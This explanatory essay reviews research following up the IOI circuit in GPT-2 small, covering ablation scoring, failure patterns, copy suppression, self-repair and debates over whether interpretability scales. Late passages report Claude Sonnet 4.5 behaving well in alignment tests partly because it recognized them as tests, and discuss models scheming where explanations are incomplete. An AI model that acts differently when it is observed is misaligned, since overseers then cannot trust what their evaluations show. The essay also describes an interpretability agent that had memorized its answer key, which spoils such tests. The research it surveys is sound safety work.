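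Ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the circuit that "Interpretability in the Wild" describes, and the median score with this method was well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the circuit must leave out something that weakens this preference in the model.

This result also complicates Variengien's explanation for his low scores, since testing connections instead of heads was supposed to be stricter. But the two tests differ, because causal scrubbing separates complete paths from input to output, which lets a single head pass on different values along different paths. Miller and colleagues left such tests out because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

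They don't think there is one correct way to measure this. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation suits someone who takes that as given. The 87% is therefore the circuit's score under one particular set of choices.

Their results for individual prompts are more worrying. Even with the method fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 20,000%. The wide spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss and supports the conference reviewer's suspicion that the average obscured errors.

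The model's own mistakes are also less random than you would expect from its average. In 2024 the blogger ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran GPT-2 small on every prompt that fits the paper's BABA templates, about 9 million. The model gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object in 1.348% of them (roughly 125,000 prompts). That is nearly twice the 0.7% in the paper, which used a random sample that also included ABBA prompts.

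Many of these failures involve the name Lisa. When Lisa gives something to Katie, the average logit difference is only 0.02, so the model gives the two names almost equal probability. The averages are also below 0.3 when Lisa gives something to Alicia, Michelle, Samantha or Lindsay, compared with about 1.8 for Lisa with anyone other than Katie. The description of the circuit doesn't depend on the names, so it doesn't explain why these pairs are hard. Larger models mostly avoid the problem. GPT-2 Medium failed on 0.044% of the prompts and GPT-2 Large on 0.064%, and ronakrm found no obvious pattern in either model's failures.

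In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi reported a much higher failure rate in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts and measured an accuracy of 79.7%. To find which internal features differ between successes and failures, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a model's internal vectors into thousands of features that people can try to label. The feature most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost exclusively when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object, but on only 7.5% of the other 255.

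The word "keys" does make the model fail more often, but the feature doesn't explain why. If the model lost track of the names because it confused door keys with encryption keys, switching the feature off should have raised accuracy on the keys prompts. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi switched it off, accuracy fell slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. They also repeated the study with five random sets of prompts. The keys prompts failed at least 75% of the time in every set, but the feature ranked first in only one.

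The 79.7% is compatible with the paper's 99.3% because the two figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever the right name scored higher than the subject's name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi let the model write its most likely continuation and required the first word to be exactly the right name. If the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 2%, it passes the paper's test but fails theirs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their accuracy as within the range that the original paper reported, but that paper doesn't report this kind of accuracy.

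The stricter scoring may also explain the failures on prompts about keys. "The" is a natural next word after "gave the keys to", since keys are usually the keys to something. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report what the model wrote in place of the name. If it was mostly "the", the model may still have ranked the two names correctly, in which case these failures would be no evidence against the circuit. Comparing the two names' logits on the same 45 prompts would show whether it did.

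## What became of the questions left open

Nanda published the recording with a list of research ideas from himself, Variengien and Conmy. His own were mostly new tasks to study in the same way, such as completing acronyms, turning names into email addresses, counting the fruit in a sentence and predicting whether a description will be positive or negative. Variengien's were about the IOI circuit. Besides asking about the position signal, he wanted to know what the MLPs do, how GPT-2 small's five induction heads differ, what the negative and backup name movers do on other text, and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do when a prompt repeats both names. Conmy suggested studying GPT-Neo and a family of Stanford models. The Stanford models all seemed to do IOI in the same way, and researchers could use them to watch the circuit form during training.

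Several of these ideas became projects, including two on Nanda's 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*. One found a direction in models' internal vectors that tracks sentiment across many tasks, and the other worked out how two induction heads in the same layer differ.

### Negative heads

Variengien had asked whether the negative name movers ever improve the model's prediction. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), a project that Nanda supervised, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found that one of these heads, 10.7, regularly does. In the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again, because repeating a recent word is often a good guess. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The paper calls this copy suppression. The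 head does the same thing on IOI prompts, where the name movers predict "Mary" and "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence, but it looks counterproductive there because the copied word happens to be correct.

The evidence comes partly from the weights of head 10.7. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For 96%, when the token appeared earlier and the model is about to predict it again, the weights favor attending to it over any other token.

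To measure how much of the head's behavior this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowered the same token's logit. They then ran the model on ordinary web text and measured how far its predictions moved from the originals:

effect explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression left / shift with the head's direct effect averaged out)

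The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads gave 95.2%, while restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes.

Wang and colleagues guessed that negative heads hedge the model's predictions, and this now has some support: removing the direct effect of negative head 10.7 turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. But McDougall and colleagues warn that better calibration could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, and they don't know why training produces these heads. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of copy suppression in Pythia, another family of language models.

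### Backup heads

The obvious possible explanation for backup heads was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each step. A model trained this way can't rely too heavily on any one component, so it might develop spares. Variengien's list included this possibility, and a commenter under the announcement thought dropout was responsible.

GPT-Neo was a way to test this, since its developers apparently trained it without dropout. According to the comments, Conmy mentions in the recording that the model seems to have some backup heads anyway. He later described giving GPT-Neo a sequence of random tokens repeated once. Four heads in layer 6 had the attention pattern of induction heads. Switching off 6.1 made the model's predictions worse, while switching off 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 made them better. But once 6.1 was off, switching off the other three made the predictions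 even worse, so they had started to help. Conmy's impression was that models trained without dropout still compensate for missing heads, but less than models trained with it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text across several model families. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much the logit falls when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found some repair for many late heads, including heads in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

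The repair was usually partial, and for the same head it varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better after losing a head that had been helping.

Some of it is just arithmetic. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points in roughly the same direction as everything else, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies what is left:

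change in logit = (*r* − 1) × original logit + *r* × change in the head's direct effect

Here *r* is the old divisor over the new one. If the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and *r* is 1.02, removing the head's contribution lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

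Other self-repair happens because later components normally cancel part of a head's contribution and have less to cancel once the head is removed. Certain MLP neurons do this, and copy suppression has the same effect. McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair on IOI after the name movers are switched off.

The backup name movers do take over when the name movers are disabled, but "backup" may be the wrong word, because on ordinary text they sometimes copy names with every other head working normally. They also started copying when Rushing and Nanda gave them the residual stream that the earlier name movers read. One explanation is that both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, and the earlier heads usually respond first and remove it. Rushing and Nanda call this speculative. The model also doesn't seem to compensate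 for losing previous token or induction heads, which is evidence against the explanation as a general account.

Rushing and Nanda think circuit research is mostly still valid despite self-repair, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that their effects stand out even when greatly reduced. Results about borderline heads are less reliable.

### Prompts that repeat both names

If the circuit works by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the indirect object again, such as "Mary was happy". GPT-2 small then rated the wrong name as more likely on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% on control prompts. The error rate rose as the explanation predicted, but it stayed well below the roughly 50% expected from a model that relied only on repetition.

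*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested both the circuit and the model. It used 200 prompts of each kind, with John always appearing twice and Mary appearing once, twice or three times.

| Mentions of Mary | Model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
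| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With three mentions of "Mary", the original circuit scores 259% of the full model's logit difference, even though its supposed method can't solve these prompts. The high score comes from a flaw in the test. The circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from the later mentions of "Mary", because ordinary prompts don't have any. The test averages out everything outside the circuit, so the heads can detect only the repetition of "John", which gives away the answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", and the full model can't benefit from it.

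They then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections when Mary appears twice and 20 when Mary appears three times. These extended circuits recover a little under 80% of the model's performance. This is good evidence that the heads aren't specific to the original templates, though the connections between them partly are.

It only partly answers Variengien's question about the S-inhibition heads. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", which helps explain the extra errors. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend mostly to "John", which helps explain why the model usually gets the answer right, but not how those two heads select "John". The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and previous token head 2.2 favors whichever name came first.

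These prompts also separate two rules that gave the same answer on the original dataset. With three mentions of Mary, GPT-2 small still predicts her name over John's on average, so it isn't just choosing the name that appears least often. It may not be identifying who is giving the drink, though, because John is always the last person mentioned and avoiding the most recent name would give the same result.

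### An answer key for automated researchers

By 2026 researchers were using the published account of the IOI circuit to test AI agents that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a circuit's components and 20 example prompts, and asked it to work out what each component does. The agent could examine attention patterns, patch activations and write its own test prompts. A second model, GPT-5, compared the agent's conclusions with the published ones. They tested the agent on six circuits, including one for acronyms, a task from Nanda's 2022 list. For IOI they used 18 heads in six groups, which matches the original circuit without the backup name movers.

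The agent's explanations came fairly close to the human ones, but so did Claude's when it got a fixed set of results and had to answer in one go. Claude had also already memorized the IOI circuit, which was an obvious problem for that test. Asked about the circuit without any experimental results, it listed the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads by number and described their functions, though it made mistakes, such as adding 1.4 and 2.2 to the duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the paper.

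This would have been easy to miss, because Claude never mentioned recognizing the task during its analysis and mostly described the heads in its own words. To find out whether it was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply. An agent working purely from memory wouldn't have got worse, so Claude was using the results to some extent. When less was scrambled, either its memory or the remaining signal could have kept accuracy up.

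The reference labels can be wrong too. In the Pythia-160M version of the IOI circuit, earlier researchers had labeled head 2.6 a previous token head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no reference answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groupings of the heads on a scale from −1 to 1, with higher scores when heads in the same group are more interchangeable. Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, random groupings averaged −0.28, and the agent's averaged 0.03. The 0.21 isn't high, but it gives the original classes some support that doesn't depend on anyone's description of them.

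### Whether such explanations scale

In the comments under the announcement, Nanda and a commenter disagreed about what the IOI result implied for harder problems, especially detecting deception. Nanda accepted that the evidence so far was equally consistent with the approach scaling up to detecting deception and with it working on easy problems but failing on hard ones. He still took the result as evidence in the approach's favor. Evidence that fits both outcomes equally well can't support one over the other, but he may have meant that the result counts against a third possibility, that reverse engineering fails even on easy tasks in real models.

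The commenter thought people should already have ruled that out, for instance because neuroscientists had worked out how toads detect prey. The commenter sided with the authors, who were more doubtful than Nanda, and expected results like IOI to keep coming even if nobody ever learned to detect deception. The commenter also argued that the methods that work on complicated questions may be ones that reveal abstract properties of a model without anyone understanding the details.

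Nanda asked what evidence would change the commenter's mind. The commenter replied with a hypothetical in which researchers extend ROME, a technique for editing facts stored in a single MLP layer, to larger parts of a network and then try to explain the result mechanistically. If they succeeded with work that grew more slowly than the range of behavior covered, that would be strong evidence for Nanda's side. If each new behavior had to be worked out from scratch, that would be evidence for the commenter's. Nanda didn't name a test for his own view in the exchange.

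Nanda's 2024 reading list describes how DeepMind researchers applied IOI-style analysis to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model, having already found the answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter. Nanda concluded that the method basically scales but is slow and painful. This shows that size alone doesn't make the method fail, but it doesn't meet the commenter's standard, since there is no sign that each explanation makes the next one easier to produce.

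In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), Nanda debated the wider question with Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the IOI paper, and Ryan Greenblatt. Nanda offered copy suppression as the best existing account of what a component does on all kinds of text. The sceptics were unimpressed because they wanted something closer to 99%, and the 77% score for copy suppression fell to between 30% and 40% under a stricter test that limited the head's query to the information that was supposed to matter.

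Like the LessWrong reviewer, they worried that an explanation could score high and still miss what matters most. By their rough calculation, an explanation that captured less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5, and could leave out everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous. Nanda found this compelling but didn't accept the 99% standard. He thought models were probably stacks of dull heuristics that interact in messy ways, and that some of the missing performance came from the damage ablation does. They replied that the explanation might be wrong. Nanda conceded that he would be notably less optimistic if he came to believe that 99% was necessary.

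The sceptics argued that a model could be scheming in whatever part of it remained unexplained. Finding evidence of deception might be much easier than ruling it out, but the sceptics wanted interpretability researchers to compare their methods with simpler ones, such as asking the model questions or training a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal values).

By 2024 Nanda saw little value in more manual IOI-style work on small models, though he still recommended thinking hard about the original circuit. In September 2025, when he led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and doubted that anything else could. But he had become "a big convert to probes", which need so little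 compute that they can run on every request. He had once seen a low chance that the field would be an enormous deal, and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

That December, Nanda, Conmy, McDougall and five colleagues described their team's change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They list self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse engineering. Their main example of the alternative is a safety audit at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in alignment tests, partly because it recognized them as tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that awareness from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers didn't need to identify a circuit to do this, and they understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

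Anthropic's interpretability team has likewise shifted from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could help with safety within about 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor what happens inside them.

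Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, is more hopeful about full understanding. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that most neurons are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Nanda disputes this, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, understanding the parts may not be enough to understand the whole network, since the IOI explanation stayed incomplete after researchers had described what most of the heads do.
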